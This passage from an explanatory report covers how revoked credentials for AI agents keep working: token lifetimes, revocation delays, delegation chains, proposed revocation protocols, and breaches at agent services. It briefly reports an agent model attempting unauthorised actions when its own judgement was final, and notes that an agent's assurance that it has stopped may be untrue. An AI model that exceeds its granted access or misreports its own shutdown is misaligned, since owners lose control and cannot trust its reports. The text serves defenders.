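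- An administrator deletes or disables the user's account.
- Somebody changes or resets the user's password.
- An administrator enables multifactor authentication for the user.
- An administrator revokes all the user's refresh tokens.
- Microsoft's risk detection rates the user as high risk.

Removing an app's consent isn't on the list, so an administrator who removes an assistant's permissions and needs its access to end quickly should also revoke the user's sessions. A password change is on the list, but it may only briefly interrupt an assistant that runs on a company's server. The assistant's refresh token survives when users change their own passwords, so the assistant can presumably get a new access token after the service rejects the old one.

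Insinuator obtained readable tokens for 740 Microsoft services and found that only 33, or about 4.5%, supported Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE). The 33 included Exchange, SharePoint, Teams and Microsoft Graph, which cover most of what an office assistant uses. Azure Storage and Azure Key Vault were not among them. Other companies can't add CAE to their own services directly. The app accessing a service also has to support CAE, and even Microsoft's own apps regularly use ordinary tokens where they could use CAE tokens. Administrators can filter the Entra sign-in logs by "Is CAE Token" to see which sign-ins CAE covers.

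CAE doesn't cover guest accounts. When several people are editing an Office document, a user who loses access through a policy change may be able to keep working in it until they close it. An agent working in the user's browser could presumably do the same.

The events that trigger continuous access evaluation (CAE) concern users, so agents with their own identity need separate protection. Collab365 Spaces' *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026) describes a version of CAE for service principals, the records that represent applications in an organisation's directory. If an administrator disables or deletes a service principal, it can lose access to Microsoft Graph within a few minutes instead of the usual 60 to 90 minutes. This works only for supported applications that request it, and licence limits apply.

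Microsoft lets CAE tokens last up to 28 hours. It argues that expiry matters less now that events end access, and that longer lifetimes make apps more reliable. Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) doubts that longer lifetimes are always an improvement. That doubt is supported by the fact that some changes don't trigger a revocation event. For example, if an administrator only removes an assistant's consent, a token with the longer lifetime might work until the next day.

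In Insinuator's tests, only 7 of the 33 services issued such long-lived tokens. Administrators can avoid them by setting any sign-in frequency in Conditional Access, which returns the access token's lifetime to 60 to 90 minutes.

#### Shared Signals: one company notifies another

The same idea can work between companies, and the OpenID Foundation (2025) approved three final specifications for it. The Shared Signals Framework defines how systems deliver security events to each other, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) covers changes to sessions, and the third covers changes to account security. Microsoft developed CAE from CAEP. Tulshibagwale (2025), in *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!*, explains that senders and receivers agree on the types of event, and that senders deliver events asynchronously, without waiting for the receiver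 to respond.

This could help with the expenses tool from the earlier example, which keeps its own session after an administrator revokes the employee's sessions at Microsoft. If Microsoft sent such an event to the tool's operator, the tool could end its session. But both companies would have to support the framework and agree on that event, and the tool would have to act on it.

The standards for making different products work together aren't finished. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026), the working group agreed in September 2026 to revise its compatibility profile for CAEP and restart the review. An administrator should therefore ask each supplier which events its product receives and what the product does with them.

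### Documented and measured delays

The Microsoft figures below come from Microsoft's documentation, except for the CAE measurements, which are from Insinuator. Leon (2026) measured the delays for Google keys in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*.

| Action | Delay |
|---|---|
| Revoke a user's sessions at Microsoft | A few minutes until refresh tokens stop working |
| Wait for an ordinary Microsoft access token to expire | One hour by default; 60 to 90 minutes in practice |
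| Revoke access through CAE | Up to 15 minutes according to Microsoft; typically 10 to 40 seconds at SharePoint and Teams, and up to 5 minutes at Exchange, when measured |
| Pass a user's disabled status to other apps | Entra's app provisioning typically runs every 20 to 40 minutes |
| Change a Conditional Access policy or group membership | Up to one day |
| Delete a Google API key | About 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of 16 |
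| Delete a newer type of Gemini API key | About 1 minute |
| Delete a Google service account key | About 5 seconds |

Insinuator measured each combination of service and event three times, checking every ten seconds, so its figures are only a rough guide. Microsoft Graph was the least predictable, with delays from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event. Only the network location rules took effect immediately in every test. In tests that Insinuator cites, some ordinary tokens also stopped working before they expired, after an administrator disabled or deleted the account.

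Microsoft warns that if an administrator disables an account and soon enables it again, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise that it is enabled, and Exchange typically takes 35 to 40 minutes.

Leon's results are more surprising because an API key doesn't rely on a separate access token that still has to expire. In each of ten trials, the testers created a key, deleted it and sent three to five requests per second until none had succeeded for several minutes. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests still worked in one trial and 5% in another. Google passes the deletion to its servers gradually, so one server may reject a key while another accepts it. A single rejected request therefore doesn't show that a key has stopped working.

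When users deleted a key, Google told them that the key could no longer make requests. Google first declined to fix the delay, then reopened the report as an urgent bug on 22 May 2026, so the delay may now be shorter. Leon advises allowing 30 minutes for a deleted key to stop working and watching its use under "Enabled APIs and services" in the Google Cloud console. The trials used keys for Google's developer services, including Gemini, not mailbox credentials. In another researcher's test, deleted Amazon Web Services access keys kept working for about four seconds.

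### When the last request can arrive

For agents that use access and refresh tokens, the maximum delay depends on *d*, the time until the revocation reaches the issuer, and *L*, the lifetime of an access token. Just before the revocation arrives, the agent can still exchange its refresh token for a new access token, which lasts for its full lifetime. The last successful request can therefore come *d* + *L* after the owner or administrator revokes the credentials. An agent that makes *r* requests a minute can make at most *r* × (*d* + *L*) requests in that time.

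Suppose an administrator revokes an assistant's access at 10:00, the revocation takes five minutes to reach the issuer, and access tokens last an hour. If the assistant gets a new token just before 10:05, it can work until just before 11:05. At 30 requests a minute, that allows up to 1,950 requests:

| *d* | *L* | Latest request after revocation | Most requests at 30 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 300 |
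| 5 minutes | 60 minutes | 65 minutes | 1,950 |
| 5 minutes | 90 minutes | 95 minutes | 2,850 |
| 5 minutes | 28 hours | 28 hours and 5 minutes | 50,550 |

The last row applies only if a long-lived CAE token is in use and no event ends it early. The figures are upper limits. If the assistant renews hourly tokens only when they expire, and the revocation arrives at a random moment, the current token has half an hour left on average. The assistant would then lose access after about 35 minutes, during which it would make about 1,050 requests.

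An agent can keep its access after its credential stops working. A Google service account key stops working about five seconds after it is deleted, but an agent may have used it just before then to get an access token that lasts about an hour. Unless Google also revokes that token, the agent still has access for about an hour.

The limit also matters for the clean-up. If the administrator deletes an unwanted forwarding rule at 10:10, the assistant could recreate it at 10:40 if its token allows changes to mailbox settings, so the administrator needs to check the rules again after 11:05.

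#### Sessions the limit doesn't cover

The formula assumes that each access token expires after a known time and that the agent can't get another one once the issuer has recorded the revocation. It doesn't apply to:

- sessions that another app keeps with its own cookie
- guest sessions, when the administrator has revoked access in the wrong organisation's directory
- new sessions that somebody starts with a password, passkey or app password
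- API keys used directly, which depend on how fast the deletion spreads and may have no expiry date
- credentials the agent has issued to sub-agents, if they don't depend on the revoked grant.

App provisioning can shorten some sessions in other apps. When an administrator disables an employee's account, Entra can pass the change on to an app, which can end the employee's sessions if configured to do so. Microsoft says updates are sent every 20 to 40 minutes, and the app may need more time to act on them. If the administrator removes only the assistant's consent, the employee's account remains active, so Entra has no disabled status to pass on.

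### Ways to shorten the delay

Providers could reduce the delay by issuing shorter-lived tokens or having services look up tokens more often, but either change requires more contact with the issuer. The table shows how much contact this involves for one agent that runs 24 hours a day and makes 30 requests a minute, again assuming that the revocation takes five minutes to reach the issuer. The look-ups are in addition to the 24 daily exchanges that hourly tokens require.

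| Method | Latest request after revocation | Messages to the issuer per day |
|---|---|---|
| Access tokens that last 60 minutes | 65 minutes | 24 exchanges |
| Access tokens that last 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 288 exchanges |
| Look-up, with the reply stored for one minute | 6 minutes | Up to 1,440 look-ups |
| Look-up on every request | 5 minutes | 43,200 look-ups |

#### Shorter lifetimes

Five-minute tokens remove most of the delay but require twelve times as many exchanges as one-hour tokens. A three-hour task would need about 36 five-minute tokens, and a brief failure at the issuer could interrupt the work. Shortening the token lifetime further helps less because the revocation still takes five minutes to reach the issuer.

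Microsoft tried shorter credential lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable and less pleasant to use without eliminating the risk. Microsoft has a huge number of users, though, and a company running a few agents on its own systems may find these drawbacks easier to tolerate.

#### Look-ups on every request

Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, reach a different conclusion from Microsoft's. They consider it extremely hard or even impossible to revoke a token that services check entirely offline, and think the delay from a look-up is usually acceptable. This seems reasonable for agents, which often take longer to choose a step than a service would take to do a look-up. But the provider must also handle the combined traffic of all its users, and if the issuer is unavailable, services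 must either refuse valid requests or accept tokens they can't check.

A provider could compromise by checking for revocation only before risky actions, such as sharing a folder or deleting mail. The agent might then keep reading messages for up to an hour after revocation, but it couldn't make the changes that are hardest to undo.

#### Limits on the number of uses

An authorization code works only once, and a provider could also limit how often an agent can use an access token. In Subramanian and Sengupta's proposal, the user signs a token that can include quotas and a spending budget, such as $5,000 for a holiday. The service checks these limits before it acts.

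Suppose each access token allows 100 requests. In the example with hourly tokens, the assistant could make 150 requests in the five minutes before the revocation reaches the issuer, then up to 100 more with its last token. The maximum falls from 1,950 requests to 250. Access could still last 65 minutes, because the assistant could save some of its requests until the end.

If several servers accept the same token, limiting the number of requests requires a shared counter, which brings back much of the overhead of look-ups. A low limit may also stop a useful agent halfway through a task, while a high one does little to reduce the risk. The number of requests also doesn't measure the harm, since an agent can share a whole folder with one request. For purchases, a spending budget is more useful because it limits the possible loss directly.

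## Revoking access that was passed on or work already started

A spending budget limits the agent that holds the token, but that agent may have delegated part of the job. An assistant preparing a contract might send the file to a document agent, which sends one page to a translation agent. Each of these sub-agents may hold a derived credential, which an issuer creates based on another credential. The assistant may also have scheduled an email to go out later. Revoking the assistant's grant doesn't necessarily stop the translation or the email.

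### What a revocation can do to a chain of grants

Database designers met this problem long before AI agents, because a database user could grant access to somebody and let that person grant it to others. Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues (2001), in *Revocations*, classified the ways of revoking such access along three dimensions. Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, define them like this:

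- Propagation: a local revocation affects only the recipient of the grant, while a global one also affects everyone the recipient authorised in turn.
- Dominance: the recipient may have a second grant from somebody else. A weak revocation leaves that grant alone. A strong one removes it too, if the other grantor's rights depend on the person revoking.
- Resilience: a deletion removes the grant, and somebody may issue a new one the next day. A negative authorization is a recorded prohibition that overrules new grants until somebody withdraws it.

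With two options on each dimension, there are eight schemes. The right one depends on the reason for revoking. For example, colleagues should probably keep the access an employee gave them if that employee moves to another department, but should probably lose it if the employee abused their rights.

The graph below has the same shape as an example in *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete*, by Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues. Each arrow is a grant, and everyone may pass their access on.

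```
Owner          --> Assistant
Assistant      --> Research agent
Assistant      --> Document agent
Research agent --> Document agent
Document agent --> Translator
```

Suppose the assistant's grant to the document agent has to go. The step-by-step rules for the four deletion schemes are in Cramer, Baniasadi and Van Hertum (2019), *Technical report of "The Knowledge Base Paradigm Applied to Delegation Revocation"*. Here they lead to these results:

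| Scheme | Document agent | Translator |
|---|---|---|
| Weak local | Keeps access through the research agent | Keeps access |
| Weak global | Keeps access through the research agent | Keeps access |
| Strong local | Loses access | Keeps access through a new grant from the assistant |
| Strong global | Loses access | Loses access |

The strong schemes also delete the research agent's grant, because all of the research agent's access came from the assistant. In the strong local scheme, the revocation creates a new grant directly from the assistant to the translator, so the translator can keep working. An owner who later finds that grant in a list might not know where it came from. The two weak schemes would differ only if the research agent had never made its grant. The document agent would then lose access under both, but the translator would lose it only under the global one.

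Removing an app from a Google Account is closest to a deletion, since the owner can approve the app again. An administrator's block on the app is more like a negative authorization. Prohibitions are harder to get right when several people issue them. Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues found that under the 2001 definition, a person could keep access even when every chain leading to them passed through someone who had prohibited that access. Their safer definition prevents this but makes deciding whether an agent has access NP-complete, which means no known method is fast for every graph. If the agents form a simple tree, the time needed grows only with the square of their number. This hardly matters to an owner with five agents, but it gives a company with thousands a reason to keep its chains short.

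Cramer and Casini also describe a timing problem. Suppose an owner has authorised agents B and C directly, and B is about to give C a second grant just as the owner performs a strong global deletion on B. If the deletion comes first, C is unaffected, but if B's grant comes first, C loses all its access, including what the owner gave it. Programs that automatically issue several grants a minute could run into this more often than people do.

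### When two agents share a sub-agent

Now change one arrow, so that the owner authorises the research agent directly:

```
Owner          --> Assistant
Owner          --> Research agent
Assistant      --> Document agent
Research agent --> Document agent
Document agent --> Translator
```

Suppose the owner wants to end the assistant's use of the document agent. If the system cuts off everything below that grant, the document agent and the translator also stop working for the research agent, although the owner authorised that work separately and still needs it. If the system withdraws only the assistant's credentials, the research agent's work continues. But if the owner had never set up the research agent, this would leave the document agent and the translator with no valid authority from anyone, though their tokens might still work.

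So neither rule is right for every graph. The system needs a record of who authorised whom, and OAuth doesn't guarantee that anybody keeps one.

### Tokens exchanged for other tokens

*RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, standardised OAuth token exchange, which an agent can use to obtain a credential for a sub-agent. The agent sends the issuer its existing token and can name the service and scopes it wants. It can also add a second token that identifies the sub-agent. The issuer checks these and returns a new token, ideally one with narrower access. In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts a minute.

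The exchange happens once and creates no "tight linkage" between the old token and the new one. Jones and colleagues say it may be desirable to pass a revocation on from one to the other, but leave this to each implementation. An issuer can therefore follow the standard fully and still let the sub-agent continue after the owner has revoked the assistant's token.

A short-lived token limits the damage unless the issuer also includes a refresh token, which the holder can use to get new ones. The standard describes this as unusual when one temporary credential replaces another, but allows it for clients that need access after the original credential is no longer valid. An owner could therefore remove the assistant and leave a translator that renews its own access every hour.

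The form of the new token also determines how easily an administrator can find the sub-agent. With delegation, the token can name both the user and the agent acting for them, and its `act` field can record a chain of agents. With impersonation, the service can't distinguish the sub-agent from the user, so the service's log may show only the user's name.

HashiCorp Vault, a program that companies use to store and issue credentials, revokes child tokens together with their parent. This keeps passed-on access from outlasting the access it came from, as long as each token has one parent. A document agent that works for two other agents could hold a token from each and lose only the one whose parent is revoked. But it would have to use the right token for each job, and revoking a token doesn't show whether it did.

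The owner usually can't see any of this. A sub-agent that the owner authorized separately should have its own entry among the linked apps, but a sub-agent using an exchanged token may not appear anywhere in the account. The owner can ask the agent service whether its sub-agents receive refresh tokens, and whether those tokens stop working when the main grant is removed.

### A command that revokes a whole agent

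The existing revocation standard, RFC 7009, handles one token per request, so an agent service with fifteen tokens spread over four agents would have to submit each one separately. Chen and Su (2026), of the telecommunications company China Mobile, propose a single request that names the agent instead of each token. Their proposal, *OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation*, is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force.

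An authorised program sends the request to the issuer at `/agent/revoke`. It must contain the agent's identifier, a reason and a number called `cascade_depth`. Zero means this agent only, and -1 means the agent and all its sub-agents, however far down. Other fields change what the request does:

- `revoke_scopes` and `retain_scopes` list the permissions to remove or keep. An owner could use them to take away mail and leave the calendar.
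- `revoke_for_duration` suspends the agent for a number of seconds. If the field is missing, the revocation is permanent, so anyone retiring an agent should leave it out.
- `context` records who made the request and from where, for later audits.

The draft's revocation reply is more useful than the success code returned under RFC 7009. In the draft's example, the issuer reports that it revoked one agent directly and three through the cascade, invalidated 15 tokens and recorded no failures. It also names the four agents, so an administrator can compare them with the agents they expected to find.

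The draft doesn't specify what to do about a sub-agent that somebody else has also authorised. A depth of -1 seems to revoke the document agent's access, so the research agent can no longer use it. A depth of 0 leaves the document agent's access in place even if nobody else has authorised it. The issuer also has to know which sub-agents exist, and the draft doesn't specify how it finds out about one that belongs to another company.

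Other parts are unfinished. The example of a failed request returns error 400 for an agent that doesn't exist, but the table of codes assigns 404 to that case. Revoking an agent a second time also produces an error, so an administrator who repeats a request after a lost connection could see "failed" even though the first attempt worked. The section on security considerations reads "TBD", and the draft's expiry date was 29 October 2026. For now, the draft is a sketch of what administrators could ask of their suppliers.

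### Revoking a single delegation

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, start from the shared sub-agent and make the individual arrow the thing to revoke. Their rule is that an agent keeps its access as long as at least one unbroken chain of grants connects it to a trusted starting point, here the owner. If G is the graph, e the arrow to remove and reach(G) the set of agents that such a chain connects to the owner, the agents that should lose access are:

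T(e, G) = reach(G) ∖ reach(G ∖ {e})

These are the agents that the owner's authority reached before the removal but not after. A program can find them by searching the graph twice, once with the arrow and once without it.

In the graph with the shared document agent, removing the arrow from the assistant to the document agent leaves the set of agents to stop empty, because both sub-agents are still reachable through the research agent. A system that cuts off everything below the arrow would wrongly stop both. If the research agent is also removed and another company runs the translator, the set contains the document agent and the translator. A system that can track only the owner's side would stop the document agent but miss the translator. Liu and colleagues call the first mistake over-revocation and the second under-revocation.

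#### Several revocations at once

Suppose the owner retires both the assistant and the research agent, and a program works out each revocation separately from the original graph:

| Arrow removed | Agents that lose access |
|---|---|
| Assistant to document agent | None |
| Research agent to document agent | None |
| Both | Document agent and translator |

Adding up the first two rows wrongly gives nobody. Liu and colleagues tested 39,991 such combinations in random graphs of 80 agents, and adding up the separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. It missed 0.24 agents on average and never more than five. The program can avoid the mistake by calculating the revocations together or by updating the graph after each one. The mistake is most likely to matter when a company removes several agents on the same day, perhaps after an incident.

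#### Evidence and tests

After a revocation, the service that holds the data also has to be able to check who has lost access, without asking a central authority. In VERA, the operator of the agent that passes access on signs each delegation, and the operator of the receiving agent signs a complete list of the delegations it has accepted. Without that second signature, somebody could hide a grant that is still valid and make an authorised agent appear to have lost access. For a graph of 2,000 agents, a program needed about two milliseconds to work out who loses access and just under half a second to check the evidence. It does this once per revocation, not for every request.

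Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a common framework for building agents, and repeated each 20 times. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had received work from more than one other agent. They then simulated 1,960 withdrawals of a single delegation. Cutting off everything downstream of the withdrawn delegation was right in only 35.7% of them, and stopping at the company's own boundary was right in 49.0%. The second method failed in all 880 cases in which an agent at another company should have lost access. VERA's rule was bound to be right every time because Liu and colleagues define the right answer by the same formula, so the poor results of the simpler rules are more informative.

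They designed the workflows themselves, so the percentages don't describe agents in everyday use. They also searched public code and extracted 47 graphs from 28 LangGraph applications written by others. In 31 of the graphs, at least one step had several parents, which suggests that sharing is common.

The rule treats every grant as sufficient on its own. It doesn't fit a payment agent that needs approval from two managers, for example, where losing either approval should stop the agent. It may also leave too much access in place after abuse. If the owner removes the assistant because it leaked documents, the shared document agent may still hold files the assistant gave it, and a valid grant from the research agent is no reason to trust those files. Liu and colleagues also rely on another system to deliver the revocation.

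### Whether agents can keep the record themselves

A developer could rely on the agents to remember who authorised whom, since they already keep notes about their work. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong et al., 2026) examines how much the agents would have to remember and how well language models remember it.

To revoke access correctly, a system needs a record of who granted it as well as who has it now. For example, a company might authorise agent 1, which then authorises agent 2 to export some data. If the company revokes agent 1's grant, agent 2 should lose access unless the company also authorised it directly. A list of current access would be the same whether or not the company had done so.

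The number of such hidden differences grows quickly with the number of agents. Suppose the owner authorises the first of five agents, the first authorises the second, and so on down the chain. Ten more grants could skip ahead, for example from the owner to the third agent. Any combination of these leaves who can reach whom unchanged, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different situations look the same today. With N agents, there are at least 2^(N(N−1)/2). An exact record has to distinguish them all, because each extra grant affects what should happen after some future revocation. For five agents, that takes only ten bits, which are trivial for a database to store but harder for a model to keep if it condenses its past into short notes.

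Choi and colleagues tested this with pairs of invented histories. The two histories in each pair lead to the same current access and are followed by the same revocation, but they have opposite correct answers. A model scores only if it answers both correctly. The limits below are in tokens, meaning pieces of text rather than credentials, and the results are comparable only within each test.

| Test | What the model received | Pairs answered correctly |
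|---|---|---|
| Four open-weight models | An extract of at most 256 tokens | 0, 0, 0 and 2 out of 16 |
| | The extract and a trusted decision | 16, 16, 16 and 15 out of 16 |
| GPT-5.6 | An extract of at most 256 tokens | 0 out of 32 |
| | The full history | 30 out of 32 |
| Qwen and Gemma | Their own notes, at most 1,024 tokens | 57 and 61 out of 96 |
| | The full history | 90 and 86 out of 96 |
| | An exact record of the grants | 94 and 88 out of 96 |

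GPT-5.6 could not have done better with the extracts, because the two extracts in each pair were identical. Its result with the full history shows it can usually work out the answer when it has the information. The open-weight models' near-perfect scores aren't impressive, because those models had received the answer.

The last test is the most relevant to agents that run for weeks. Qwen and Gemma read the events in batches of eight and updated their notes after each batch. The exact record would have fitted within the limit every time. When a revocation was supposed to spread to further grants, Gemma's notes failed the check for every pair. A typical fault was recording a grant without the earlier grant it depended on. In the cases about expired grants, 30 of Gemma's 32 pairs of notes passed the check, but Gemma then answered only 15 of those 30 correctly.

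All the histories were synthetic and the study used few models, so newer ones may well do better. But the remedy, a program that checks each action against the real record before allowing it, doesn't depend on the model. In another test, where Qwen's own judgement was final, it attempted eight unauthorised actions in 128 episodes, and all eight went through. In a separate run of the same size with the program in place, Qwen again made eight unauthorised attempts, and the program blocked them all. An owner shouldn't rely on an agent's assurance that it has told its sub-agents to stop, or that it no longer has access.

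### Work that has already started

Even a perfect record of grants does not show which actions are still pending, such as an email waiting to be sent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives several examples of work that can outlast its approval. A sub-agent may continue after the main agent has changed its plan. An agent may repeat an action that succeeded if the confirmation was lost. Saved results can remain available after the agent has lost access to their source.

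Pressing "stop" in an agent product may not stop everything the agent is doing. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the pause, cancel and time-limit functions of six widely used open-source agent frameworks, and none fully delivered what the names of these functions imply. Some actions took effect while a person was still deciding whether to approve them, and others after the user had cancelled the task. The problem lay in the frameworks, not the language models. It rarely showed in ordinary customer-service tasks because the models tended to make changes one after another. Khan recommends a gate outside the framework that every action has to pass before it affects anything.

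Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, build on this and ask how to prove that a revoked authorization can't cause anything new. They call their answer root-scoped quiescence. A root is an authorization from which others derive, such as the owner's grant to the assistant. Quiescence means that nothing further can happen under that root, though work under other roots may continue.

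A task can appear to be cancelled when work it started can still go ahead. For example, an assistant might place a message in a queue and make a reservation with a provider. The controller (the program that shuts the assistant down) then receives confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the token and sees that the assistant's program has closed. But the queue has already accepted the message, and a remote worker can still use it to turn the reservation into a booking.

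#### The cut and the fences

Each root has a version number. The protocol starts with a cut, in which a central ledger retires the current version, say version 4. After that, nobody can create or extend access under version 4. The ledger also fixes the list of services involved and the list of messages in transit between them.

The cut alone doesn't stop work that already has permission. For that, each service has to put up a fence, a rule in its own system that refuses every further action under version 4. Until it does, it may still accept such actions, but it has to account for each one afterwards with a signed receipt. Here is how this could go for the assistant:

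| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9:58 | The assistant queues two emails and reserves a hotel room | All three depend on version 4 |
| 10:00 | The ledger records the cut | Nobody can pass on version 4 any more |
| 10:01 | The mail service accepts the first email | The email goes out |
| 10:02 | The mail service puts up its fence | It issues a receipt for the first email |
| 10:03 | The queue submits the second email | The mail service refuses it |
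| 10:05 | The hotel service puts up its fence | It refuses any later attempt to confirm the room |

The protocol doesn't compare clocks across companies. Each service decides from its own log whether an action came before or after its fence.

Accurate reports from two services can miss a message in transit between them. The sender may report that it has nothing left to send just before it sends a message, and the recipient may report an empty inbox just before that message arrives. Each message therefore has a unique number, and the services must show that exactly one of three things happened to it: the recipient accepted it, a fence rejected it, or it expired.

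Zhu and Wang's system handles shared sub-agents more carefully than VERA does. For each piece of work, it records every combination of roots that would be sufficient and which one is in use. If the document agent is working under the assistant's root but could also work under the research agent's, it may switch, and the system records the switch in a receipt. The document agent must continue with the same task and can't gain wider access. If the work needs both roots, it ends when either is revoked. Zhu and Wang require an explicit switch because otherwise the assistant's authority could persist under the research agent's name.

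#### Three verdicts

When the services have reported, a separate program checks the evidence and reaches one of three verdicts:

- *Quiescent*: every service has its fence, and the reports account for all the work and all the messages.
- *Not-Quiescent*: the evidence shows something that can still act, such as an open task or a message nobody has accounted for.
- *Indeterminate*: the checker has found no open work, but some evidence is missing or contradictory.

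If the hotel service in the example never replies, the verdict is Indeterminate, however long the owner waits. If the mail service also reports an open task, the verdict is Not-Quiescent, because a known problem takes precedence over missing information. Neither repeated retries nor the agent's own statement that it has stopped can change either verdict to Quiescent.

"Quiescent" also has a narrow meaning. The email sent at 10:01 remains sent, and agents under other roots may still be running.

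#### The assumptions

Zhu and Wang prove that the checker never wrongly reports Quiescent, provided that nine assumptions hold. These include that nobody can forge the evidence, that a crash doesn't erase a fence and that every new grant passes through the central ledger. The most demanding are that the list includes every service the agent could affect, and that each service enforces its fence and reports all the relevant work. They need two more assumptions to prove that the checker eventually reports Quiescent.

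They also prove that if a service can neither list its open work nor enforce a fence, no outside observer can reliably tell whether any work is still pending. A mail provider that only revokes tokens can do neither, so the verdict for most ordinary mailboxes would have to be Indeterminate.

#### What the tests cover

Zhu and Wang tested a working version with 17 cases, and all 17 ended as they had specified in advance. Five groups show most clearly what the fence contributes. In each, a worker program had already scheduled an action before the controller intervened:

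| What the controller did | Did the late action take effect? |
|---|---|
| Cancelled the task and received confirmation | Yes, in both cases |
| Made the cut but put up no fence | Yes, in the one case |
| Made the cut and put up the fence | No, in both cases |
| The same, followed by a restart | No, in the one case |
| The same, with a second process still holding old data | No, in the one case |

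Neither the cancellation nor cutting off access was enough to stop the late action, but the fence stopped it. Other cases covered shared work, messages in transit and services that gave no evidence.

A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results. Zhu and Wang also tested it on 44 altered records, for example one with a message moved to the wrong side of the cut. They recalculated the digital fingerprints so that the checker couldn't detect the changes from a mismatch. It rejected all 44, but these contain only the kinds of error that Zhu and Wang thought of.

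Zhu and Wang tested the protocol without any real provider. The worker ran as a separate process on the same system, the "services" were entries in a local file, and the "actions" were harmless records. The fence worked because Zhu and Wang had written the service that enforced it. Such tests can find mistakes in the protocol's logic, but they can't show whether Gmail or a hotel's booking system would list every scheduled job or refuse an old request at the right moment, or how often the verdict would be Indeterminate in practice. Zhu and Wang make no claim about real services and say that each would need its own tested connection to the protocol. Until providers build these connections, an owner who removes an agent still has to check each service for queued messages, scheduled tasks and open bookings.

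## Incidents in which credentials outlived their purpose

Since 2023, several companies have published accounts of incidents in which a credential worked longer than anyone intended. In some, intruders stole credentials stored by an agent service or another supplier. In others, a company knew about a theft and replaced its credentials but forgot one. An agent could also create or keep a credential on its own.

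### Tokens stolen from agent services

Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Customers connected it to their accounts at Salesforce, where many businesses keep customer records, and some also connected it to Google mailboxes. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that intruders used stolen Drift tokens to export Salesforce data from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. Salesloft indicated at the time that customers who hadn't connected Salesforce were unaffected.

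That was wrong. On 28 August, the investigators confirmed that the intruders had also stolen tokens for Google mailboxes and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts. Google then revoked those tokens and switched off the connection. The tokens had apparently remained valid for about eight days after the revocation at Salesforce. The assistant and the file tool in the earlier example pose the same problem.

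Google's investigators told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The intruders also searched the exported data for passwords and for access keys to other services. Revoking Drift's tokens did not invalidate those passwords and keys, so each organisation had to find and replace them itself.

The breach at Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, began at a different agent service, Context.ai. In June 2025 Context.ai released AI Office Suite, whose agents could act in users' other accounts. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), Vercel was not a customer, but at least one of its employees signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

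In March 2026 Context.ai discovered an intruder in its cloud environment. It hired investigators, informed one customer and shut down the environment and the product. It did not learn until April, partly from information Vercel provided, that the intruder had probably taken users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown. Closing the servers could remove Context.ai's own copies of the tokens, but not any the intruder had taken. Context.ai doesn't mention having asked Google in March to revoke the tokens.

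Vercel (2026) found that the intruder took over the employee's Google account, then the employee's Vercel account, and then read settings where customers had stored API keys and database passwords. Vercel reported a "limited subset" of customers and later found a small number more, but gave no figures. It also warned that the theft at Context.ai might affect hundreds of users at many organisations. Neither company has said when the intruder first used the employee's token, so outsiders cannot tell how long the token worked.

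Vercel told customers that deleting their projects or accounts was not enough. The stolen keys give access to systems outside Vercel and keep working until the customer replaces them.

#### What Composio could and couldn't revoke

Composio supplies ready-made connections between agents and other services, so it stores tokens for many people who may never have heard of it. In May 2026 an intruder got into its systems through an internal agent that monitored them. Composio (2026) listed 5,001 leaked GitHub connections, 12 for Gmail and 29 others, some of them its own test accounts. Together these were about 0.3% of its active connections. The intruder probably also had access to 5,241 of the API keys that customers use to connect to Composio.

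Composio first revoked the connections it knew had leaked, along with all users' GitHub tokens. On 23 May it revoked the exposed API keys and advised customers to have their users revoke every connected account. That night it began deleting all API keys created before 11 p.m. on 22 May. By 25 May it had revoked tokens across about 100 services and was asking more than 50 providers to revoke others. According to *Composio Tool Deprecation* by Hatz AI, a customer, Composio first indicated that Hatz was not affected, then recommended late on 23 May that all users replace their keys and reset their connections.

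Composio couldn't revoke some connections, under 5%. Google sometimes returned "token is not revocable" but continued to accept the token. This happened with apps that a Workspace administrator had approved for the organisation, and with OAuth clients that had already been deleted or disabled. An agent service that deletes its client before revoking the tokens may therefore be unable to revoke them. Composio also couldn't revoke most of the API keys that users had stored with it, so users had to replace them at each provider.

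Composio's figures imply roughly 1.7 million active connections. If the five percent it couldn't revoke is a share of all of them, that might be as many as 84,000 connections. The intruder did not necessarily have access to these, since Composio says it revoked every connection it had listed as leaked.

Composio also confirmed that deleting a connection in its product doesn't guarantee that the token has stopped working at the provider. Hyperagent, a Composio customer, independently verified the revocations that Composio had been able to make (*Composio Security Incident*, 2026). Mintlify, another customer, revoked its own credentials for Composio but reported only that it had "attempted" to revoke its own customers' credentials.

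The intruder also used some Composio employees' stolen Gmail tokens to enter internal systems that send sign-in links by email. This was a real attack using the route from a mailbox to other accounts, which earlier studies had measured only as a possibility.

#### Shorter and longer misuse

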